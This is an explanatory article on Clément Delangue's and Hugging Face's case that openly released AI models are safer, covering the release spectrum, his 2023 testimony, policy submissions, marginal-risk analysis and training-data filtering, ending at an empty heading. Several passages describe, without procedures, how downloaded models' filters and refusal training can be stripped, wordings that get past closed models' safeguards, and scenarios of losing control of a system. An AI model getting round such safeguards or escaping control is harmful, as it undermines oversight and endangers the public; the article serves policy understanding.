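# Clément Delangue and Hugging Face's case that open AI is safer

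## Hugging Face, and what it means to release a model openly

Clément Delangue is a French entrepreneur who co-founded Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, and runs it as chief executive. He argues that AI becomes safer and more accountable when developers publish their models and research for outsiders to examine. "Regulators can't regulate something that they don't understand," he told TIME in 2023. He disagrees with people who think the most capable models should stay under their developers' control, including executives at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One of them, Guillaume Princen, voiced their worry about open models on Bloomberg TV in October 2026, and Constantin (2026) reported his remarks in *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*.

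Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a narrower position. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Delangue and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a letter in 2026 urging the US government to support open models rather than restrict them, according to Nolan (2026) in *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*. OpenAI and Google signed it too, although they depend on selling access to closed models, so the dispute does not divide companies neatly by what they sell. Anthropic was the only leading developer to decline, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

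### The company and its platform

Delangue met Julien Chaumond, an engineer with a computer science degree from Stanford, in 2011. Thomas Wolf, who has a doctorate in quantum physics and had worked as an intellectual property lawyer, soon joined them. The three founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016 to build a chatbot for teenagers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hugging Face, the French start-up that became AI’s warehouse*. They raised $1.2 million in 2017, Turing Post reports, and Delangue spoke at the time of a future where everyone would have an AI friend. The founders later dropped the chatbot and turned to professional users. They became known for Transformers, a free library of code for loading and running pretrained language models.

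The platform, known as the Hub, does for models roughly what GitHub does for software. A developer uploads a model along with a page of documentation, called a model card. Other people can then search for the model, download it, or upload an altered version. The site also holds datasets and small web applications, called Spaces, that show what a model can do. According to The Decoder, Delangue has said that Hugging Face hosts nearly as many private models as public ones. A private model is open only to the organisation that owns it.

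In September 2026, Huang (2026) reported in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the platform had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and that more than 200,000 companies used it. His figures for datasets and applications are probably low, since theCUBE Research counted a million datasets and 1.44 million applications (called Spaces) in August. Most of the models get very little use. In a March report on the state of open-source AI, Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most popular models, about one in ten thousand, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

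### How Hugging Face earns money

Hugging Face makes most of its money from data storage, renting out computing power to run models, and tools for managing AI systems. In June 2026 Delangue said that annualised revenue had passed $100 million and that the platform was free for 97% of its users, according to State of AI's *The Frontier Labs Ate Hugging Face's Future. $13 Billion Is What's Left* (2026). About 50,000 organisations pay, an average of about $2,000 a year each. By August Nolan put revenue at roughly $150 million a year and reported that the company was close to profit.

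All of this depends on other people releasing their models. Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini have never had a page on the Hub, because their developers do not give out the files. If more developers withheld their models, or governments forced them to, Hugging Face would have less to host and its customers would have less reason to rent machines from it. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*, Nvidia warned in a securities filing that government restrictions on Chinese models could materially harm Hugging Face's business. That is easy to believe, since Chinese models made up 41% of the platform's downloads in the year before the March report.

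So Delangue has a commercial interest in the policy he recommends. The July 2026 essay *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* makes this point about several backers of open models, including Hugging Face and Nvidia, while granting that there are serious arguments for openness. Delangue, in turn, discussed how companies can use safety as cover for their business interests in a May 2026 interview with Turing Post. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and cheap open ones compete with them. Since both sides stand to gain from being believed, their motives are a poor guide to which of them is right.

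### What weights are

To run a language model, a program turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and uses the result to choose the next fragment of text. It then repeats the process for each later fragment. The weights are the numbers the program multiplies by. They start out more or less random. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly compare the model's predictions with real examples and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

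Those numbers encode nearly everything the model can do. The program that uses them is short by comparison and fairly standard, so for practical purposes a file of weights is the model. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model and alter it.

The hardware needed to run an open model varies widely. According to Hugging Face's March report, the mean size of models downloaded in 2025 was 20.8 billion weights, up from 827 million in 2023. At two bytes per weight, a model of that size is a file of about 40 gigabytes, too big for most home computers to run comfortably. But a few very large models pull up the mean. The median was 406 million weights, which takes up less than a gigabyte and runs on an ordinary laptop.

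Training a large model costs far more than running it. A university that could never afford the training may well be able to study or adapt a model someone else has trained, which is much of why researchers want weights in particular.

### The range from closed to open

Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a paper she wrote at Hugging Face, described six levels of openness rather than just "open" and "closed". She based them on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Researchers still use her scheme. Nathan Lambert (2026), for example, cited it in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, when explaining that openness is a spectrum.

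At one extreme, nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed model, and the public may not know it exists. Solaiman's examples were Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher. The category has since become more important. In November 2026, Liu (2026), in *模型太强而不敢发布”？*, relayed reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models so strong that many of their own staff doubted whether the public could safely have them. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that keeping a model inside the company does not guarantee it is safe.

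Some developers release a model in stages. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it studied possible harms. This approach depends on keeping the later versions private until their release. Stability AI planned something similar in 2022 for its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering it first as a service, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

Most people use AI through a service. When someone uses Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, their text goes to computers that Anthropic controls and the answer comes back, while the model's weights stay there. A model that users can reach only this way is a closed model. Solaiman split such services into two levels. A hosted model offers little more than a page for typing questions. An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software send requests directly, and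 sometimes lets customers train a variant on the developer's machines.

Gated access means that a developer lets people use a service or download a model only if they identify themselves or accept certain conditions. Hugging Face offers it for models on the Hub, and Delangue told TIME that a developer might use it to share a model for research only. Solaiman judged gates on downloads unreliable, because someone who has legitimately received the weights can pass them to someone without access, but she still thought the gates were worth having as a barrier.

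Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the licence may set conditions on their use. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is one of the strongest open-weight models. Lambert explains that a business selling access to K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot above a threshold of $20 million, and that very large products have to display the model's name. Other developers set far fewer conditions. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, has the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the licence notice.

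Open-source AI is the most open kind of release. The American research institute Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its weights, training data and the code that produced the model, so another laboratory could in principle repeat the work or trace an odd behaviour back to the text it came from. Definitions differ on how much a developer must hand over. Lambert's requires the data itself, whereas the one from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, accepts sufficiently detailed information about the data. Both also require a licence without conditions like K3's. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall somewhere in between, since the company publishes much but not all of their training data.

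People often ignore the distinction in everyday speech, and Hugging Face's own report on "open source" AI deals at length with models whose developers released only the weights. The distinction matters for Delangue's argument because much of what he says about accountability concerns knowing how a model was made, which the weights alone do not show. In 2024 comments to a US agency, Hugging Face recommended judging openness by at least the datasets, the trained model, and the way the developer trains and deploys it. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) reports that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads on Hugging Face's platform in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

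### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

The two camps largely agree on the practical effects of publishing a model. Solaiman described the resulting loss of control in a paper that Hugging Face funded, and Amodei grants that open weights have value for businesses, developers and researchers.

Outsiders can record the numbers that pass through each layer of an openly released model and see the probability it gives to every possible next word, which a service may hide. They can also run any tests they like, for as long as they like, on a model that stays the same. Researchers who work through an API have no such assurance. According to Hugging Face's comments, the developer may force a change of version or may process inputs and outputs in ways researchers cannot see, and automatic blocks may shut out people who are testing in good faith.

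Users can also adapt the model. Some fine-tune it, which means they continue the training on their own examples so that the weights change to suit a language, a profession or a house style. Others compress it by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on a cheaper machine. By March 2026 the Hub held more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Users can also run a model privately. A hospital with its own servers can use an open-weight model on patient records without sending them to the developer.

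Because the model now runs on other people's machines, the developer also loses ways to monitor and restrict its use. A company that runs a service handles every request itself, so it can keep records, limit how much one customer uses, and close the account of somebody who seems to be writing malware. It can do none of this with a copy on a stranger's computer, and Hugging Face concedes in its comments that local use is harder for the developer to monitor. Licences can forbid harmful uses, but Solaiman noted that they are difficult to enforce when nobody can fully observe what users do.

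The developer also cannot take back a model it has published. With a hosted service, it can switch the service off or repair a fault for all its customers at once. After publication, a repair reaches only the people who choose to download the new version. Hugging Face can remove a model from the Hub or restrict access to it, and the company maintains that this drastically reduces availability. Neither step affects the copies people already have, or files that spread by torrent, where users' computers pass pieces directly to one another with no central host. xAI released its model Grok by torrent in 2024.

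Open release also makes safeguards easier to remove. Filters that screen questions and answers are separate programs. On a hosted service, the developer runs them and users cannot turn them off, but someone who downloads a model can leave them out. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, so the refusals come with the download, although fine-tuning can weaken them. Users regularly find wordings that get past closed models' safeguards too, but the developer can see this happening and respond, whereas someone who has stripped the safeguards from a downloaded copy can keep using it indefinitely.

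## Delangue's testimony to Congress in June 2023

Delangue made his case to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 22 June 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The hearing was about how Congress could support AI in the national interest. The committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, was worried that Chinese researchers were catching up with American ones.

The House Science Committee's official record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists four other witnesses. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist at Harvard, had led Twitter's work on accountability in machine learning. Dewey Murdick directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Shahin Farshchi was a partner at Lux Capital, a venture capital firm that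 had led Hugging Face's latest funding round, so both he and Delangue stood to gain if the company did well.

### The argument for access

In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, Delangue (2023) argued that researchers with access to a model and its training data can study how the system behaves, audit it and reduce its risks. If the developer keeps them private, he wrote, researchers, auditors and democratic institutions cannot check its claims, and the secrecy can hide illegal or harmful data.

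He applied this to copyright when Darrell Issa, a California Republican, asked whether AI companies should pay for the books they train on. Delangue replied that nobody can know which copyrighted works went into "black box" systems, so nobody can decide. That is a fair point about secrecy, but publishing the weights would not have helped Issa much, because he needed a list of the training data.

Chowdhury gave the hearing an example of an outside audit. At Twitter, she had let the public examine the program that cropped users' photos and had run a contest to find its biases. Members of the public discovered two problems that her own team, full of PhDs, had not thought of: a single dot on a photo could change the crop, and the program tended to cut out people in camouflage.

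Delangue also wanted developers to document their models and datasets in a standard form, including details such as who funded the work. He argued that a developer who has to write down a serious risk may decide not to go further in that direction, and that the documents leave a record for later review. He mentioned BLOOM, an open language model from BigScience, a research collaboration that included Hugging Face. BigScience had published the carbon emissions from training the model. Delangue asked for documentation from every developer, open or closed, so this part of his case does not depend on anyone releasing weights.

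Delangue next argued that a few rich organisations dominated AI and gave outsiders little access to their new systems, although they had built some of them on open research. He said openness would let universities, nonprofits and policymakers "counterbalance the power of big private companies", an argument he took further after the break-in of July 2026. Farshchi (2023), in *Written Testimony Before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*, wrote that training one of the largest language models cost more than $100 million and that the computing power came from Microsoft, Google or Amazon. He compared the situation to Standard Oil, and told Congress to question companies that cited safety or competition as a reason for secrecy.

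### The risks Delangue conceded

Delangue acknowledged that openness carries risk, writing that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors". He added that people can misuse any system, however its developer releases it. That is true, but it leaves open how much a release increases the risk of misuse. Hugging Face took up this question of marginal risk in its later policy submissions.

Delangue proposed several remedies. Developers could put sensitive models behind gated access or release them in stages. The platform and its users could label and moderate content. Responsible-use licences, known as RAIL, could let developers legally enforce the uses they intended. Filters could block harmful outputs, as the one released with the image generator Stable Diffusion was meant to. He also asked Congress for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had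 written a framework for managing AI risks. NIST could help researchers agree on how to measure those risks, and could adapt its framework to specific kinds of system, such as language models.

Most of these measures do little to stop someone who already has the weights and intends harm. Better testing is more promising because a developer can do it while it can still decide not to release the weights.

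In July 2026, Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Delangue about people using Spaces, the small applications on Hugging Face's platform, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The committee cited WIRED's *Hugging Face Has a Deepfake Nudes Problem* (2026), published two days earlier, and asked who was responsible for preventing misuse: Hugging Face, the person running the Space, the model's developer or some outside provider. Moderation should work best on Hugging Face's own site, because the company hosts the Spaces and can take them down. It therefore cannot blame this kind of misuse on the loss of control that follows a download.

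### The watermarking research

Delangue cited research at the University of Maryland on watermarking as evidence that openness helps safety. Watermarking hides a statistical mark in AI-written text so that a program can later recognise the text as AI-written. The researchers used OPT, a language model that Meta had released openly.

Before choosing each next word, a language model scores every word in its vocabulary, and words with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. Just before the choice, the Maryland method uses the preceding text and a key to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list, then adds a small bonus to the score of every green word. This makes the model more likely to choose a green word when several words would do, but the bonus is usually too small to displace a red word that is clearly right, so the text still makes sense.

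A program with the key can check a passage without the model by rebuilding the lists and counting the green words. Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. A human writer who knows nothing about the lists will choose green words about half the time, so a 200-word passage should contain about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. If the program counts 150, that is about seven standard deviations above the expected number, too many to believably attribute to chance.

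The researchers needed access because they had to change the scores across the whole vocabulary at every step and see how the text changed. They could do this with OPT on their own computers. An outsider can't add the bonus through a service that returns only finished text.

This is good but limited evidence that open models make some safety research possible. The Maryland team needed a model that wrote fluently, not the most capable one, and gated access would have served them just as well. Watermarking is also a slightly awkward example for Delangue. The program that runs the model adds the bonus, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out, whereas a company with a closed service can apply the watermark to everything its users receive.

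### The Stanford scores

Delangue also cited a comparison of AI developers that Stanford researchers had published a week before the hearing. *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) checked ten developers against the draft of the Act that the European Parliament had just adopted.

The draft contained 22 requirements for developers of foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on. Bommasani and colleagues used the 12 they could judge from public information: three on data, two on computing power, four on the model itself and three on deployment. A developer could earn from 0 to 4 points on each, for a maximum of 48. The two lead authors independently scored every developer and mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). All four authors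 then settled the differences.

BLOOM came first with 36 points. GPT-NeoX, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, came second with 29, according to The Decoder. Tech Brew (2023) reported the totals for Google, OpenAI and Meta, and Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) reported those for Anthropic and the German company Aleph Alpha.

| Developer | Model | Points out of 48 | Share of maximum |
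|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face/BigScience | BLOOM | 36 | 75% |
| EleutherAI | GPT-NeoX | 29 | 60% |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 27 | 56% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 25 | 52% |
| Meta | LLaMA | 21 | 44% |
| Anthropic | Claude | 7 | 15% |
| Aleph Alpha | Luminous | 5 | 10% |

Delangue's written testimony put BigScience "above 75%", a minor error, since it scored exactly 75% and the Stanford researchers had written "at least 75%". His spoken statement was less precise. He told the committee that Stanford had found BLOOM the model most compliant with "the EU AI Act", which was still a draft. The EU reached political agreement on the Act only in December 2023, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024).

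The bigger problem is that the scores mostly measured disclosure. Developers earned points for telling the public about their data, energy use or test results, so a developer could have scored well by frankly describing a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged leaving out a few of the most substantive requirements because they could not assess them from outside. Disclosure still matters for safety. Kevin Klyman, a co-author, told Axios that developers often do not reveal how well their precautions work, so "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are."

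Open releases did well on data and computing power, where EleutherAI earned 19 of 20 points. Closed models did better on deployment, where PaLM 2 earned 11 of 12, because a developer that runs its own service can monitor and influence how people use it. Delangue told Congress about EleutherAI's lead on disclosure but did not mention the closed developers' lead on deployment.

Publishing weights also didn't guarantee a good score. Bommasani and colleagues counted LLaMA as an open release, and it scored below both GPT-4 and PaLM 2. They calculated that a developer matching the better of OpenAI and Hugging Face on each requirement would score 42 points. Much of the improvement they wanted was better documentation, which a closed developer can provide without releasing its weights. The study therefore supports disclosure rules more strongly than it supports open release.

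### What the other witnesses said about open release

Matheny made the most direct case for caution. Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, had asked how to keep basic research open without endangering national security. Matheny answered that researchers were only starting to learn how people could misuse the largest models, for example to develop cyber or biological weapons. He wanted developers to evaluate and red-team such models before publishing them, because afterwards "we're unable to take it back". (Red-teaming means having experts attack a system to find its flaws.)

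In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) also recommended risk assessments before training begins and a requirement that companies report very large models. He suggested a threshold of 100 billion parameters (weights). BLOOM, which Delangue praised, has 176 billion, so the rule would have covered models like it.

After Matheny proposed testing models before release, Delangue added that secrecy slows the United States down more than it slows China. But testing a model before release is not the same as keeping it secret, and nothing in Delangue's testimony rules out such a test. He wanted better risk evaluations himself. Matheny's reasoning suggests that a developer should withhold a model that does badly on the test, but Delangue never said whether any result would justify that.

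They also disagreed about what the government should regulate. Delangue compared AI to software and thought the rules should apply to particular uses in particular industries. Matheny thought regulators might not know a large model's dangerous uses in advance, so somebody had to test the model itself. Delangue's approach works well enough when the user is a bank or hospital that a regulator can hold responsible, but it offers less protection against an anonymous person who has downloaded a copy of the model.

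Chowdhury (2023) agreed with much of Delangue's complaint, and in *Submitted Written Testimony for Full Committee Hearing* called it "irresponsible" to unleash purely closed systems on society. But she proposed a different solution. She wanted independent researchers and auditors to get access from companies and legal protection from lawsuits when they look for flaws. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already agreed to give the British government access to their models. She thought companies could address worries about privacy and trade secrets with technical tools that let auditors work on sensitive data without exposing it.

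Her proposal would deliver much of the accountability Delangue wanted without letting everyone download the model. But someone has to grant the access, and a company may choose friendly auditors or limit what they can see, whereas nobody needs permission to examine an open model.

Murdick (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, called for better shared resources, including the open-source models that many AI systems rely on, and more third-party auditing. He said little about the risks of release.

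### Openness and the national interest

Delangue based his appeal to the national interest mostly on history. He credited America's lead in AI to papers and code that anyone could use, such as *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. He said the lead was shrinking as American companies became less open.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had studied computer science and generally supported open source, was not convinced. He asked how America could stay ahead if its competitors "simply copy it". Delangue pointed to the published papers again. Lieu said he was fine with open research but could not see how companies would make money if they gave everything away. The history Delangue cited does not resolve that objection, because a competitor who reads a paper still has to pay to train a model, while one who downloads the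 weights gets the trained model for free.

In 2023 Murdick told the committee that language models did not seem to be a high priority for China, whose leaders feared that they would produce politically sensitive text. But by August 2026 Delangue was citing Chinese models' 41% share of downloads on Hugging Face. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one company may download the same model many times while another downloads it once and serves millions of people. Even so, American companies are now building on Chinese models, whereas Lieu had worried about Chinese companies copying American ones.

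A witness named Cable told the House Homeland Security Committee that companies want models they can fine-tune for their own purposes, that the Chinese ones perform best, and that no American developer offers an open-weight frontier model. He thought the best response was to encourage American open-weight models with safeguards. Microsoft (2026) similarly argued in an open letter in August that a strong open ecosystem would matter more to American leadership than any single frontier model.

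The Republican chairs of two House committees called US companies' use of Chinese models a security risk, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead.

Delangue's national-interest argument is stronger than it was in 2023, because companies that want an open model can still get one from China if American developers keep their weights private. But the argument is about who should supply open models, and it would hold even if they were no safer than closed ones.

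The chairs' warning is also hard to reconcile with the idea that access is enough to establish trust. American companies already have the weights of these Chinese models and can test them for as long as they like. Part of the remaining suspicion is surely political, but there are also technical reasons for it. Weights come with no record of what went into training, and tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

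## Hugging Face's policy submissions and the case for restricting weights

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public about the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models. Delangue had told Congress the previous June that openness can attract malicious users, but he did not say how much a release adds to what those users can already do. The inquiry gave Hugging Face a chance to answer that question.

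### What Hugging Face told the NTIA

In its response that March, Hugging Face argued that the risks of open-weight models are mostly like those of other software and depend on how people use them. It thought officials should compare the models with ordinary tools as well as with closed models. A propagandist, for instance, may find human writers cheaper than a language model, and a hostile government would probably rather build its own system.

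Hugging Face called nonconsensual sexual images of real people the most serious and pressing new risk. It said the most worrying models were far smaller than those regulators had in mind, and a group with moderate resources could train one from scratch. A rule covering only the largest models would therefore miss a harm that was already happening. This is a good reason not to regulate by size alone, but it has little bearing on what a much more capable model might do.

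Hugging Face said open weights would be riskier than a hosted service only if an attacker needed fine-tuning that the service did not offer, a filter could recognise the malicious content, and the service's safeguards withstood simple attempts to get round them. Closed models' safeguards often failed in 2024, but it follows from these conditions that open models become riskier by comparison as closed developers get better at stopping misuse.

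In describing the benefits of open models, Hugging Face concentrated on evaluation. Researchers have to run a model on hardware they control to measure its energy use, and they may need numbers that a service hides to find out how much training text the model has memorised. Open models also make new tests cheaper to develop. The company's researchers had developed bias tests on open image generators before applying them to commercial ones. Security researchers used Meta's LLaMA 2, an open model, to develop an attack that extracts part of a closed model through its API.

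The company repeated Delangue's request for more NIST funding and asked the government to give public-interest researchers models and computing power. It wanted developers to report voluntarily which evaluations they had run, in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also suggested extra scrutiny, including cybersecurity audits, for models, whether open or closed, that run on large amounts of cloud computing.

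Hugging Face opposed using a single number to decide which models are dangerous. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had prompted the inquiry, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Hugging Face replied that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do and that developers would adapt to any fixed threshold. Like Delangue in 2023, it preferred rules for particular uses. A weakness of its alternative is that a developer with alarming test results could choose not to disclose them.

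### How the company's argument changed

Hugging Face had been more willing to accept binding rules in Europe. In July 2023 it published the paper *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* with EleutherAI, GitHub, Creative Commons and two other groups. The European Parliament's draft would have required every developer of a foundation model to set up a quality management system, involve independent experts and keep documents for ten years. The groups objected that volunteers could not do this. EleutherAI had been a volunteer project for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

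They did accept duties of transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment for all foundation models on the market. They wanted the heavier duties to apply only to models that companies deploy commercially or that pass a threshold set by a new EU AI Office. They also wrote that openness and transparency alone would not ensure good outcomes.

By March 2025 President Trump had revoked Biden's order, and the White House was asking for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Hugging Face (2025) now argued mainly that open AI would strengthen American leadership, lower costs and help more businesses adopt the technology. It hardly discussed misuse. Its security section was about protecting the organisations that use AI, for example by letting them run a model on computers with no internet connection. That is an advantage of open weights, but it does not protect anyone from a malicious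 user.

Hugging Face also made an economic case, writing that $4 billion invested in open systems could generate $8 trillion in value for the companies using them. But the figures come from a study of open-source software, not AI models. The $4 billion is roughly what it would cost to write the world's widely used open-source code once, and the $8 trillion is what companies would spend if each had to write its own copy. The difference is the amount saved by sharing code instead of duplicating the work, not the return on a new investment.

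### The case for testing before release

Opponents of unrestricted release begin with the fact that nobody can undo it. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made this argument to the same inquiry in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024). He noted that people may discover a dangerous ability only later, when new techniques or tools bring it out. So even a model that passes every test at release may turn out to be more dangerous than its developer thought.

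Hugging Face answered that closed developers might not withdraw a dangerous model either, because withdrawal is expensive once customers have built the model into their products. The point about incentives is fair, but a court or regulator can still force a closed developer to withdraw a model, which is impossible once the weights are public.

The second premise is that users can remove a published model's safeguards. Withers explained that safety training makes a model less likely to follow harmful instructions but mostly leaves the underlying ability in place. Further training can also add abilities, and he worried that states with private collections of hacking material could use them to improve a downloaded model. Hugging Face agreed in its comments that safety training is not very robust.

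Withers also questioned the comparison with open-source software. When programmers publish code, other people can find and fix its flaws, which protects users. But much of the danger from a powerful model comes from users who want to do harm, and more inspection does not stop them. Weights are also very hard to interpret, so outsiders cannot check them for faults as they would ordinary code.

The third premise, that some misuse would be catastrophic, is the most disputed. Elizabeth Seger, Noemi Dreksler, Richard Moulange and colleagues argued for it in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They expected that some near-future models could cause enough harm, for instance by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, that the risks of publishing them would outweigh the benefits. They did not claim that the open models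 of 2023 were that dangerous.

If all three premises are true, a developer should test its most capable models before publishing them and withhold any that prove too dangerous. Amodei called for such testing in 2026. Seger and colleagues thought developers could get many of the benefits of openness in safer ways, such as staged releases and special access for researchers and auditors.

Withers acknowledged that open weights benefit research and business, and he did not want every model withheld. He suggested that the United States might let models spread when they were about as good as China's or slightly better, and discourage the release of its most advanced ones. He also warned that Chinese laboratories could download models they lacked the chips to train. In both cases he assumed that the United States would supply the best open models. Chinese companies now publish many of them, so American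 restrictions would do less to keep such models from China, or from criminals anywhere.

### Marginal risk and how to measure it

The main reply to this case is that it is based on a model's total danger rather than its marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, other open models and ordinary tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman and colleagues developed the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Hugging Face, where co-author Yacine Jernite works, cited the paper in its response to the NTIA.

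Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing the risk that open models add. An analyst first describes a specific threat, including who the attacker is, then estimates how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. The analyst then presents evidence that open models make the threat worse, judges how easily society could defend itself against the increase, and states the assumptions and uncertainty. Under this method, showing that a model will explain something dangerous isn't enough, because the same explanation may be in a library.

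Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of them. They concluded that the research was too thin to estimate the marginal risk of open models for many threats. This only means that nobody had measured the risk well, though supporters of openness sometimes treat it as good news.

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous an attacker could make them. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker with good engineers and plenty of computing power, and trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They then ran OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities on these versions and compared the results with those of other models.

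The worst-case versions performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. They were slightly better than other open-weight models at some biology tasks but not much more capable overall. OpenAI used these findings in deciding to publish the weights.

For example, suppose an attacker can complete 40% of a set of tasks with the best open model already available and 43% with the new one. Releasing the new model adds only 3 percentage points, not 43, because the attacker would still have the old model if the new one were withheld.

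The right comparison is therefore with what an attacker can get, so the other open models are a better baseline than o3, which people could use only through a service with safeguards. Test scores are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a small improvement could matter a great deal if it helps someone past the one step that used to stop them. Even so, the study is much better evidence than a general assurance that open models are safe.

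### When the reply from marginal risk weakens

The reply works best when an open model is somewhat behind the most capable models of the time. If the open model is the most capable, there is no equal or better model to point to, and its whole lead counts as marginal risk. In its Action Plan response, Hugging Face said that open models had caught up with closed ones and in some cases surpassed them. Its example was OlympicCoder, a small model of its own that beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 at coding. The more often open models surpass closed ones in dangerous abilities, the weaker the company's argument that a release adds little risk.

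Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose each of ten releases raises some dangerous ability by 5% over the best open model before it. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor, but together they raise the ability by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). To catch this, someone has to compare each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with the best existing open model, and decide in advance how much total risk is acceptable.

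### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

The case for withholding models would be weaker if a safeguard kept working after a model was published. Hugging Face had mentioned one possible safeguard of this kind to the NTIA, which was to leave harmful material out of the training data. The developers of StarCoder 2, an open model for writing code, had already removed known malware from its training data.

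Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper, Quentin Anthony and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. To filter the data, they flagged suspicious documents using a list of key terms, then used a second program to check those documents more carefully. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

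The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. When the researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material, the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after the main training failed after less than a tenth as much training.

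This is encouraging, but filtering has limits. The models could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool. They were also small by current standards, and a larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains. Filtering seems harder to apply to hacking, because an attacker needs largely the same skills as a good programmer. Developers also have to filter the data before training, so filtering offers no protection from models whose developers did not do it.

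### Delangue's view of extinction risk

At a WIRED event in Miami on 5 November 2026, Delangue went further than his company's submissions and put the probability that AI will cause human extinction near zero. According to IT之家's *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车* (2026), he said the main danger came from a few companies building frontier models in secret. He wanted more developers to build and examine models in public so that they could keep one another in check.

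Jornal 24 Horas' *O risco da IA para a humanidade é 'próximo de zero'* (2026) reports that he also said many other things could destroy the world. That may be true, but it is no reason to think AI won't destroy it. More substantially, he returned to his 2023 complaint about concentrated power, arguing that talent, computing power and the best models naturally tend to gather in a few companies.

Many AI researchers give much higher estimates, putting the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far more, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to make it safe, warned in September of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction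 warning* (2026).

The dispute over weights depends only partly on these estimates. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could kill millions of people without threatening humanity's survival, and Withers based his case on national security. Someone who agrees with Delangue about extinction can still want developers to test their models before releasing the weights.

A high estimate does not show that closed models are safer either. A company could lose control of a system whose weights it never published, and outside scrutiny might have helped to prevent it. But if publishing a model would let thousands of people run a system that nobody can reliably control, keeping it secret looks less dangerous. The case for restricting a particular release depends on how much it would raise or lower the chance of catastrophe, which Delangue's overall figure does not measure. His estimate matters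 most in borderline cases, where a test leaves a small chance of disaster. Someone who puts that chance near zero will publish, but would probably wait if they thought it was a few per cent.

### What governments decided

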